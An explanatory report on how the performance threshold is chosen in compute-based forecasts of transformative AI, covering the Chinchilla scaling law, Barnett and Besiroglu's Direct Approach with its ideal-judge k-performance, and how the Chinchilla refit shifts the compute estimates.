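# Choosing the performance threshold in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

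## Why a compute-based forecast needs a performance threshold

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term describes an effect rather than a kind of machine, forecasting a date requires tying it to something measurable. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay for Epoch AI, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, dates the arrival to the first year when gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses a long-run projection in its own forecast that implies growth of about 1.9% a year. Barnett also counts transformative AI as having arrived if world energy consumption passes the same 130% mark, in case economic statistics miss the change, or if the human population falls below one billion,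 in case AI does enormous harm without an economic boom.

Some forecasts use training compute to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Training compute is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. By this rule, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the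 largest known training run.

### The four parts of the forecast

A compute-based forecast needs an estimate of the training compute that transformative AI requires. It also needs projections of how much developers will spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar will buy, and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the compute required.

Epoch AI's interactive forecast, first published in 2023, combines these year by year. It multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar to get the physical compute available. The forecast's figures for 2023 are $61 million for the largest run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which give about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It then multiplies physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year to get effective compute, and counts transformative AI as achievable once effective compute exceeds the requirement. Because every input is uncertain, the program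 repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. The probability for a given year is the share of repetitions in which effective compute has exceeded the requirement by that year.

Effective compute is a convenient but rather imprecise measure. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A more recent Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year from algorithms and data together, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Better measurement might not produce a single figure, because the gain may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small versions of the transformer,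 the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. If that pattern holds at larger scales, no single multiplier converts one year's compute into another's, and a requirement expressed "in 2023 algorithms" is only a rough guide to much larger runs.

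Still, spending, hardware prices and algorithms all have track records that forecasters can extrapolate, even if they disagree about whether the trends will last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. The product of those two rates is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute reported on the same page.

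The compute requirement has no comparable record, because nobody has built the system in question when the forecast is made. Forecasters therefore have to estimate it from theory or analogy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used analogies with brains and evolution, while *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) started from the measured behaviour of language models.

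### What the scaling law predicts

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for one in ten. Its overall loss is the average per token over a large body of real text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

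Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose, and Hoffmann and colleagues take E to correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the average surprise of such a predictor. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: a network with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor however well its developers train it. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Epoch AI's description of its forecast prints 306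 for A, which would shrink the size penalty by a quarter.)

Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the formula, and then scaling both up tenfold and a hundredfold, gives these results:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Distance above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
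| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to E. The distance never reaches zero.

The lower rows warrant caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the loss of larger ones less well, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. A forecast of transformative AI may extrapolate the formula across ten or more orders of magnitude of compute.

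Even if the formula were exactly right, it would predict only loss, which measures how well a model predicts tokens. A model would score a loss of 1.94 if it gave the right token a probability of about one in seven every time, and the floor of 1.69 corresponds to a little under one in five. We can't tell from these figures whether a model between the two could design an experiment or find the flaw in a proof.

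Test scores partly show how ability changes with compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute, and average scores on two broad collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, rose fairly smoothly with scale. But a forecaster would still have to say which test score amounts to transformative AI, and models tend to max out such tests within a few years.

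### The entropy of text as a threshold

Barnett's first attempt, *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), set the threshold for "human-level" performance at the entropy of text itself. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character (a bit is about 0.69 nats). Barnett collected record results on several language-modelling benchmarks, fitted straight lines to them over time, and calculated when each line would cross 0.6. One version of the calculation gave a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034. Varying the threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 shifted the dates by a few years at most.

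That robustness came mostly from the straight lines. A straight line falls at a constant rate and continues below the true entropy of text, which no model's loss can do. The curve of Hoffmann and colleagues flattens out toward E, so reaching a threshold of E would require infinite compute, as Barnett and Besiroglu point out in their 2023 report.

Barnett conceded in the 2021 forecast that a model whose loss equaled the entropy of text would technically be superhuman. It would have to assign the exact probability to every continuation of every document, which no human writer does and no human job requires. He later abandoned that threshold. A finite training run can reach a "human-level" threshold only if the threshold is above E, and the forecast depends on how far above. In the table, setting it 0.12 above E instead of 0.06 cuts the required compute by a factor of 100.

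### Why human prediction cannot set the level

The obvious alternative is to set the threshold at how well people predict text. Shannon got his upper figure of 1.3 bits by having people guess the next character. Barnett estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had already beaten that figure.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people guess the next token in random passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

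Some of the gap may come from tokens often splitting words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also ran a second game to estimate human loss, since top guesses don't measure the rest of the probability distribution. In it, 54 people judged which of two candidate tokens was the real one and said how confident they were. People again did worse than small models, but the estimate is rough because some players found the scoring confusing, the interface allowed only eleven levels of confidence, and the method heavily penalizes badly calibrated answers.

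Even with those doubts, human-level next-token prediction is plainly the wrong threshold. It would have counted models of GPT-2's size as human-level, though people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences between the tasks. To predict well, a model has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible continuations, and it gains from tracking details no reader would notice, while a person writing coherent text needs to find just one good continuation. Prediction also rewards breadth of knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also raises the possibility that the models predicted better because they stored more general knowledge than people do, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

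Barnett's 2021 forecast cited one other estimate of human performance, from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, which put human-level perplexity (loss on an exponential scale) at about 12 per word. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected that estimate, and their objection looks right. Shen's team had asked people to rate how human various sentences seemed, fitted a cubic curve relating those ratings to the perplexity of the weak models then available, and extended the curve far beyond the data.

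### The Direct Approach in brief

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach uses people as judges of text rather than predictors of it. If E really is the entropy of text, then the amount by which a model's loss exceeds E is its KL divergence from real text, which is the average evidence per token that distinguishes the two. The smaller this gap, the more text a judge has to read before recognising that a machine wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's k-performance, and they use a slowdown factor to account for human judges being slower than an ideal one. The forecaster chooses a length at which the imitation would be good enough for the task, perhaps the length of a scientific paper, and works back through the scaling law to a loss and an amount of compute.

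Barnett and Besiroglu infer ability from imitation by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". On this assumption, if an expert cannot tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as those mathematicians. Competence does not imply indistinguishability, however, since a program can play superb Go in a style no one would mistake for a human's. The compute figure is therefore a soft upper bound, because a model may be able to reach the same ability with less compute if it doesn't have to imitate humans faithfully. The forecaster must also choose how long a text the model has to produce without being distinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that this choice may be a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law, and call any guess at it "extremely speculative".

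## How predicted loss becomes a length of convincing text

The scaling law predicts a loss in nats per token, but the Direct Approach needs a length of text. KL divergence connects the two. Let p(x) be the probability that a human writer produces token x next, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to the same token. The model's loss on human text is the average of −ln q(x), and it splits exactly into two parts:

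loss = average of −ln p(x) + average of ln(p(x)/q(x))

The first average is the entropy of human text. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones and positive otherwise.

Suppose that at some point in a sentence human writers choose "but" and "however" equally often, while a model gives "however" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4. The entropy of the writers' choice is 0.693 nats, the model's loss is 0.714 nats, and the KL divergence is the difference, about 0.02 nats. Similarly, if E is the entropy of text, subtracting it from a language model's overall loss L gives the model's KL divergence, which under the scaling law is KL = L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β.

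### The ideal judge

Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, reads one token at a time, and starts at even odds between human and machine. After each token, the judge adds the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p(x)/q(x)), to a running total. In the example, each "but" adds 0.22 in favour of a human writer and each "however" subtracts 0.18. By Bayes' rule, the total is the logarithm of the odds that a human wrote the text. The judge stops once the total reaches ln(γ/(1−γ)) or its negative, where γ is the confidence the judge wants. For 90% confidence, the boundaries are ±2.20, which correspond to odds of nine to one either way.

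Abraham Wald devised this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1943. According to TU Berlin's course notes, *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, the problem was how to judge a batch of shells while testing as few of them as possible. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that if the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average, whichever hypothesis is true (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). No reader or detection software can therefore match the ideal judge's error rates with fewer observations on average.

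How long does the ideal judge take? On human text the total rises by KL per token on average. Wald also showed that the average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average rise per token. If the total stops exactly on a boundary, it is on the correct one with probability γ and on the wrong one with probability 1−γ, so its average there is (2γ−1) · ln(γ/(1−γ)). Dividing by the rise per token gives

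expected tokens ≈ (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL

The numerator is 1.76 at 90% confidence, 2.65 at 95% and 4.50 at 99%, so the choice of confidence level matters fairly little. For the model that overuses "however", the judge would need to see about 86 choices between the two words.

This is the textbook expression with both error rates set to 1−γ. Barnett and Besiroglu's printed equations match it only after two corrections. One of their two formulas for the expected length has a stray minus sign, so it returns a negative number of tokens, and a line in the appendix has ln γ where the boundary should be ln(γ/(1−γ)). Barnett and Besiroglu also leave out an exponent, 1/(α+β), when they copy Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. These errors don't undermine the argument, but anyone who programs the method from the printed equations will get wrong numbers.

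Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses a simpler rule, ln 10 divided by KL, for a judge who stops at odds of ten to one. The rule ignores the cases where the judge stops on the wrong side, so its lengths are about a fifth too long. Liu also notes that a model's loss averages over human text, so it gives the speed at which evidence builds up when a human is writing. When the machine is writing, the speed is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over the machine's own text, which no scaling law gives. Liu assumes that the two speeds are about equal once the model is close to human. In the example of "but" and "however", they are nearly equal, at 0.0204 and 0.0201 nats.

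### Slower judges

No human reader knows exactly how often a model writes "however". Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with the slowdown factor, s, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than the ideal judge. In their main version, the human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal judge after every token, but only 1/s as far. They also describe a judge who notices just a fraction 1/s of the evidence and weighs what they notice correctly. Taking a full step one time in s moves the total by KL/s per token on average, and so does taking a step 1/s as long every time. On either picture the expected length grows in proportion to s:

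k-performance ≈ 1.76 · s / KL, at 90% confidence

The research group Convergence Analysis gives an example from chess. If an ideal judge needs 25 moves to tell a program from a person, a judge who takes in a tenth of the evidence needs 250. Barnett and Besiroglu write in one sentence of their report that k-performance scales with the inverse of the slowdown factor, but this contradicts their own model.

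The two judges differ even though their averages are equal. A judge who shrinks every step by a factor of 50 reaches apparent odds of nine to one only when the true odds are 9^50 to one. That judge would claim to be 90% sure but almost never be wrong, and would need about 2.20 · s / KL tokens, a quarter more than the formula gives.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the slow judge implausible for a related reason. People could notice their own slowness, estimate the factor and update faster. This objection seems fatal if the judge makes every update too small, since a reader whose "90% sure" verdicts always proved correct could learn to reach them sooner. But updating faster can't help a reader who overlooks most of the evidence. So the slowdown factor makes more sense as a measure of how much evidence people miss.

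Sempere's own guess was that human judges also make errors, sometimes mistaking evidence of a machine for evidence of a human, or the reverse. Suppose each token carries only a little evidence and the judge misreads the direction of 40% of it. That judge will feel 90% sure after about 2.4 / KL tokens, only a third later than the ideal judge, but will be right about 61% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the same judge would need to read 25 times as much text as the ideal judge. In general the multiplier is 1/(1−2e)², where e is the share of evidence misread, so a share of 43% produces a slowdown of about 50. A slowdown factor can therefore account for errors if whoever measures it checks how often judges are right as well as how soon they feel sure.

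### Chinchilla as an example

Using the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters give a size penalty of 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083 nats. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens give a data penalty of 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163 nats. The sum is about 0.247 nats, so the ideal judge needs 1.76 / 0.247, or 7.1 tokens. A judge 50 times slower needs about 356 tokens, perhaps a long paragraph. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a similar slowdown, with a median of 53.1 taken from a poll of the organisation's staff.

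A forecast that starts from compute alone gives a slightly different answer, because it assumes the compute is divided optimally between model size and training data. With the same rounded scaling-law parameters, the best use of Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP would have been to train a model of about 32 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 0.240 nats above E, and the two judges would need 7.3 and about 365 tokens.

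Seven tokens, only five or six words, is a rough figure because the derivation assumed that the total stops exactly on a boundary. Brown (2011) explains in a lecture, *Sequential Detection of Discrete-Time Signals*, that the total usually stops close to a boundary if each sample carries little information. But for a model like Chinchilla, a single odd word can push the total far past the boundary of 2.20. The approximation gets better as models improve, because a smaller KL divergence generally means that each token changes the total by less.

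A forecaster starts with the required k and works back to the loss. If k is 1,000 tokens and the slowdown factor is 50, the KL divergence must fall to 1.76 × 50 / 1,000, or 0.088 nats. The model's loss must then be no more than about 1.78, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart shows a power law between compute and k-performance, since the line is straight and both axes are logarithmic, although they describe the relation as linear.

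### What a k-performance of 250 means

Barnett and Besiroglu apply k-performance to any task by counting samples of behaviour instead of tokens. The judge can be as strong as one likes, with tools and unlimited time. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster, where one sample is one move. The grandmaster would need 250 moves on average to recognise the program, and the vast majority of games end sooner. Over a single game the program would be very hard to tell from a grandmaster, so it probably plays about as well as one, or better. The compute needed to train a program to that k-performance would then be an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster-level chess.

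"Very hard to tell" slightly overstates the difficulty, because a judge who has not yet reached 90% confidence still has some evidence and can guess. If each move carries only a small amount of evidence, a judge with a k of 250 who has to guess after 80 moves will be right about 70% of the time. With a text exactly as long as the model's k-performance, the judge will be right about 83% of the time. To hold the judge to 60% on texts of a given length, the model's k-performance would have to be around 14 times that length. If a forecaster sets the required k equal to the length of a document, a judge will therefore still often be able to identify the model's documents, and real indistinguishability at that length requires a much higher k.

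### From imitation to competence

The argument that indistinguishability implies competence is that a model lacking a skill the task needs would sometimes show this in its output, and the judge would count it as evidence that a model wrote the text. A judge who finds no such evidence over a long stretch of output has also found no missing skill. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model that generates long, new code bases similar in all relevant respects to those on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. One of those respects is whether the code compiles into working software, so the model must have learned to program, at least in a functional sense. They trace the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine passes by convincing a questioner that it is a person.

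A competent model can still be distinguishable from a human, as the superb but inhuman Go program showed, because a judge can use any difference between them. KL divergence counts differences in style as well as in competence. A model that writes "however" too often raises its KL divergence, as does one that botches a proof, though only the botched proof matters to someone who wants mathematics done. Part of the estimated compute therefore goes to mimicry that no employer would pay for, which makes the estimate an upper bound.

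Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform the economy without doing the task in the forecast, which is usually scientific research. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as models broadly like today's remain dominant. Its interactive model corrects for the bias by reducing each estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. Epoch AI doesn't show how it derived the five sevenths, so the correction is best read as a judgement.

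The premise is also weaker for a human judge than for an ideal one. An ideal judge misses nothing, so passing that judge rules out a visible lack of skill. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 overlooks 98% of the evidence, and the method counts everything overlooked in the model's favour. That is harmless if the judge misses tiny differences in word frequency. But if the judge misses the fact that an experiment could not have worked, the model passes without the competence that the forecast attributes to it, and the compute figure may be too low instead of too high. Convergence Analysis defends the adjustment by arguing that AI becomes transformative when its work is good enough by human standards, not by those of a perfect Bayesian. That seems fair for a film script, but a drug trial or a bridge can fail because of flaws that a human reader missed.

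### Is text the right kind of random process?

Wald's test assumes independent observations, and words are not independent. The ideal judge can handle this by using the probability of each token given all the text before it, but the evidence may still not build up at a steady KL per token. For independent samples, the law of large numbers guarantees that it does in the long run. For text, Barnett and Besiroglu rely on the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, which gives a similar guarantee if the process is stationary and ergodic. A process is stationary if its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading, and ergodic if one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone with only one speech, in which any two long stretches have the same statistics.

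Barnett and Besiroglu concede that natural language is neither stationary nor ergodic, but defend the assumption that it is as a useful approximation. Documents clearly differ from one another, and a paper on enzymes does not become representative of all human writing however long it is. This variation makes the average test longer than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all documents are easy for the judge, with a KL divergence of 0.4 nats per token, and half are hard, at 0.1. The overall loss reflects only the average of 0.25, from which the formula gives 7 tokens. The ideal judge needs 4.4 tokens on the easy documents and 17.6 on the hard ones, or 11 on average. This gap is tolerable, but it can widen if the documents that matter, such as scientific papers, are all of one kind.

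Sempere wondered whether texts containing new scientific discoveries might break the assumption, and whether "all text" should include texts that nobody has written yet, though he said he had not thought much about ergodicity. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a 1981 proof by Tze Leung Lai that Wald's test remains nearly the shortest for dependent data if the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough. But the proof covers only the limit as error rates approach zero, whereas a judge who stops at 90% confidence accepts an error rate of one in ten.

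A more worrying assumption is that E equals the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E by extending a curve, so strictly it is the lowest loss that their kind of model can approach when trained on their kind of data. A model with a different design, or one that takes in more of the preceding text, might reach a lower loss. If the true entropy were just 0.05 nats below E, scaling up their kind of model would never bring the KL divergence under 0.05. The ideal judge would then need at most 35 tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need at most about 1,760.

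Other estimates of entropy are too coarse to check this. Liu converts E to about 0.54 bits per character and compares it with results from guessing games and file compression, which mostly cluster around 0.8. Nearly all of those results are upper limits, and they come from different collections of text. The 0.05 nats per token that would cap the judge's reading at 1,760 tokens is only about 0.016 bits per character, far less than the gap between 0.54 and 0.8.

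### Rare tells and a changing slowdown

Sempere also questioned the assumption that the judge's total stops close to the boundary. A model's output might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's most of the time but occasionally contain an obvious giveaway, as image generators' output did with malformed hands and a chess program's might with one unnatural move. A single giveaway would push the total far beyond 2.20.

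A model might write exactly like a person except for one odd phrase, which appears once in 1,000 tokens of its own text and once in 100,000 tokens of human text. One appearance multiplies the odds that the text is machine-written by 100, which is enough to end the test. The formula gives a k-performance of about 1,860 tokens from the model's loss. The ideal judge stops after about 890 tokens of machine text on average, usually when the phrase first appears. With human text, the judge needs about 2,190 tokens on average for the absence of the phrase to become convincing. The formula is therefore about a factor of two too high for machine text and somewhat too low for human text. Gary Lorden proved an inequality in 1970, also described by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, that limits how much large jumps in the odds can lengthen such a test. Sempere did not expect much error from this source, and the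 error here is small compared with the uncertainty in the slowdown factor, which Epoch AI's poll put between about 10 and 290 (15th to 85th percentiles).

Tells are a problem for the assumption that the slowdown factor is constant. A human reader who knows a model's odd phrase will catch it every time, and so needs about as much text as the ideal judge, which makes the factor roughly 1. But a reader has almost no chance of noticing that a model writes "however" 60% of the time instead of 50%, and in that case the factor could be in the hundreds. The factor therefore depends on which flaws a model has, and developers tend to remove the conspicuous ones first. If the remaining flaws are statistical traces, human judges will fall further behind the ideal judge as models improve, and a given required k will take less compute than the formula implies. If the remaining flaws are in reasoning and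 only become apparent over several pages, experts may do relatively better against strong models than against weak ones, and the formula will understate the compute needed. Barnett and Besiroglu predict a constant factor and propose to test it by timing readers against models whose KL divergence is known, but Liu doubts that anyone can compute the ideal judge's side of the comparison, because it requires the true probability of human phrases that may appear nowhere in the available text.

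## How an error in the threshold becomes an error in compute

Suppose a forecaster sets the required k at 1,000 tokens when 10,000 would have been right. Because k-performance is inversely proportional to KL divergence, the model's KL divergence from human text has to be ten times smaller than the forecaster assumed. Under the scaling law, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, that takes about three million times as much compute.

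### Deriving the elasticity

Under the scaling law, the KL divergence is the sum of a size penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the compute, 6ND, almost unchanged. It lowers the size penalty by α% of its value and raises the data penalty by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel, so

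α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The ratio between the two penalties is therefore the same at every scale. With the rounded constants α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size penalty makes up 45% of the KL divergence and the data penalty 55%.

To make the KL divergence ten times smaller, then, a developer has to make each penalty ten times smaller. That takes 10^(1/α), or about 870, times as many parameters and 10^(1/β), or about 3,700, times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of the two, which is about 3.3 million. For any required k and slowdown factor s,

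required compute ∝ (k / s)^(1/α + 1/β)

The exponent is the elasticity, here 2.94 + 3.57 = 6.51. Put the other way round, the KL divergence falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), or −0.154, so doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of it. Hoffmann and colleagues also derived formulas for the best N and D at any compute budget. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the constant of proportionality. At 90% confidence,

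C ≈ 6 · (814 · k / (1.76 · s))^6.51

A tenfold error in k therefore changes the compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and even a twofold error changes it by a factor of about 90. By comparison, Grok 4 took about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla, or just under three orders of magnitude more.

### Three thresholds

The table below applies the formula to a judge with a slowdown factor of 50. The three lengths correspond roughly to a page, a scientific paper and a short book. The figures were calculated for this report from Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded constants.

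| Required k (tokens) | KL divergence allowed (nats) | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.157 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 5,600 | 0.0157 | 9.9 × 10^13 | 5.1 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^31 |
| 56,000 | 0.00157 | 8.6 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 9.9 × 10^37 |

A forecaster who is unsure whether to set the threshold at the length of a page or a paper is choosing between about 10^25 and 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The paper-length threshold would also require about 37,000 times as much training text as Chinchilla used.

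All three rows lie well beyond the experiments behind the formula. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-compute comparisons was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The compute in the first row is about 3,000 times that, and in the second about ten billion times. Even small errors in the constants matter a great deal when extrapolating this far, and the published constants turned out to have larger ones.

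### The mistake in the original fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their data as a table, but they had plotted the runs as dots coloured by loss, in a file format that stores each dot's exact position and colour. The replicators used this plot to recover 245 of the more than 400 runs. They excluded five outliers, which were large models trained on very little text, and fitted the same formula to the other 240. Barnett was also one of the four replicators, so both creators of the Direct Approach helped correct the constants it relied on.

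The original numbers already looked odd. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that β/(α+β), the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that estimating it that precisely would require about 600,000 training runs. The constants also implied that training on about 70 tokens per parameter would make the best use of compute, but Chinchilla used 20, a ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported.

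The main cause was a mistake in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues used a program that adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the misfit between formula and data. They averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best fit. They have confirmed this explanation. Rounding β made the error worse. Its fitted value was 0.2849, according to a comment in the paper's source files, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

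The constants in the next table come from Besiroglu and colleagues. The elasticities and compute figures are new calculations from those constants, again using a slowdown of 50 and a confidence level of 90%.

| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 1.89 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 463.3 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 12,530 |
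| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.345 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.452 |
| Elasticity | 6.51 | 6.46 | 5.61 | 5.11 |
| FLOP for k = 560 | 9 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| FLOP for k = 5,600 | 3 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^28 |
| FLOP for k = 56,000 | 1 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^37 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^33 |

The refit cuts the compute for a paper-length threshold by a factor of about 130. Rounding caused most of the original formula's poor match to the data, but it accounts for less than a factor of two of this reduction. The remaining factor of about 70 comes from the fitting program stopping early, which affected the match much less. A formula can therefore fit the existing runs nearly as well as the best one does and still be far off in the range the forecast uses.

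The refit also raises Chinchilla's own k-performance, from 356 tokens in the earlier example to about 560. By this estimate, Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had already reached the threshold in the table's first row.

Putting the five outliers back lowers the paper-length requirement by another factor of ten. That column is only a rough guide, because B's standard error is about five times its value, and the exponents printed for that fit give β/(α+β) = 0.57, while the same table lists 0.512. Still, it's uncomfortable that five of the 245 training runs can change the requirement so much.

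The replicators could have misread the figure, because its colour scale let them recover each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, not much less than the 0.0157 nats that separate a paper-length model from a perfect one. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked part of the result with a different program. They refitted the formula to 115 runs from another of Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, which plots loss on an axis instead of by colour. Their confidence interval for β/(α+β) was about 0.045 wide, close to the replicators' 0.05 and more than forty times the width first reported.

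This rules out careless reading as the source of the wide interval. It is weaker evidence about the elasticity, because β/(α+β) depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. Doubling both exponents would leave β/(α+β) unchanged but halve the elasticity.

### Why a small change in the exponents matters so much

At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the original rounded formula predicts a loss of 2.23 for the best model and the refit predicts 2.22. The reducible part of that loss differs much more, at 0.54 nats in the original and 0.40 in the refit. k-performance depends entirely on this reducible part, but no experiment measures it directly. Training runs measure only the total loss, and a formula with a low irreducible loss and a slowly shrinking reducible part can fit those measurements about as well as one with a higher irreducible loss and a reducible part that shrinks faster.

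The different exponents compound that disagreement. Over ten orders of magnitude of compute, the original formula shrinks the KL divergence 34-fold and the refit shrinks it 61-fold. Achieving the refit's reduction under the original formula would take about 40 times more compute. Most of the change comes from β. Cutting the data penalty tenfold takes about 3,700 times as much text in the original formula and 540 times as much in the refit, while the increase in parameters needed to cut the size penalty tenfold hardly changes.

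The refit's standard errors on α and β are about 0.02 each, and moving both by that much in the same direction changes the elasticity to 5.3 or 5.9. Errors in the five constants are correlated, since a higher E tends to go with steeper exponents, so varying one constant at a time poorly represents the possible forecasts.

A better check is to look for other sets of constants that match the data just as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) does this for four collections of training runs, including Chinchilla's. It fits the formula by the standard method, then searches for alternatives that match the data at least as well but give the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Some of that spread reflects imperfect fitting, as the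 standard method's misfit was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. However, on artificial data, two formulas with misfits within 1% of the lowest possible still differed by a factor of 75. Even with the refit, a paper-length threshold requires extrapolating nearly 100-million-fold, compared with 300-fold in these tests.

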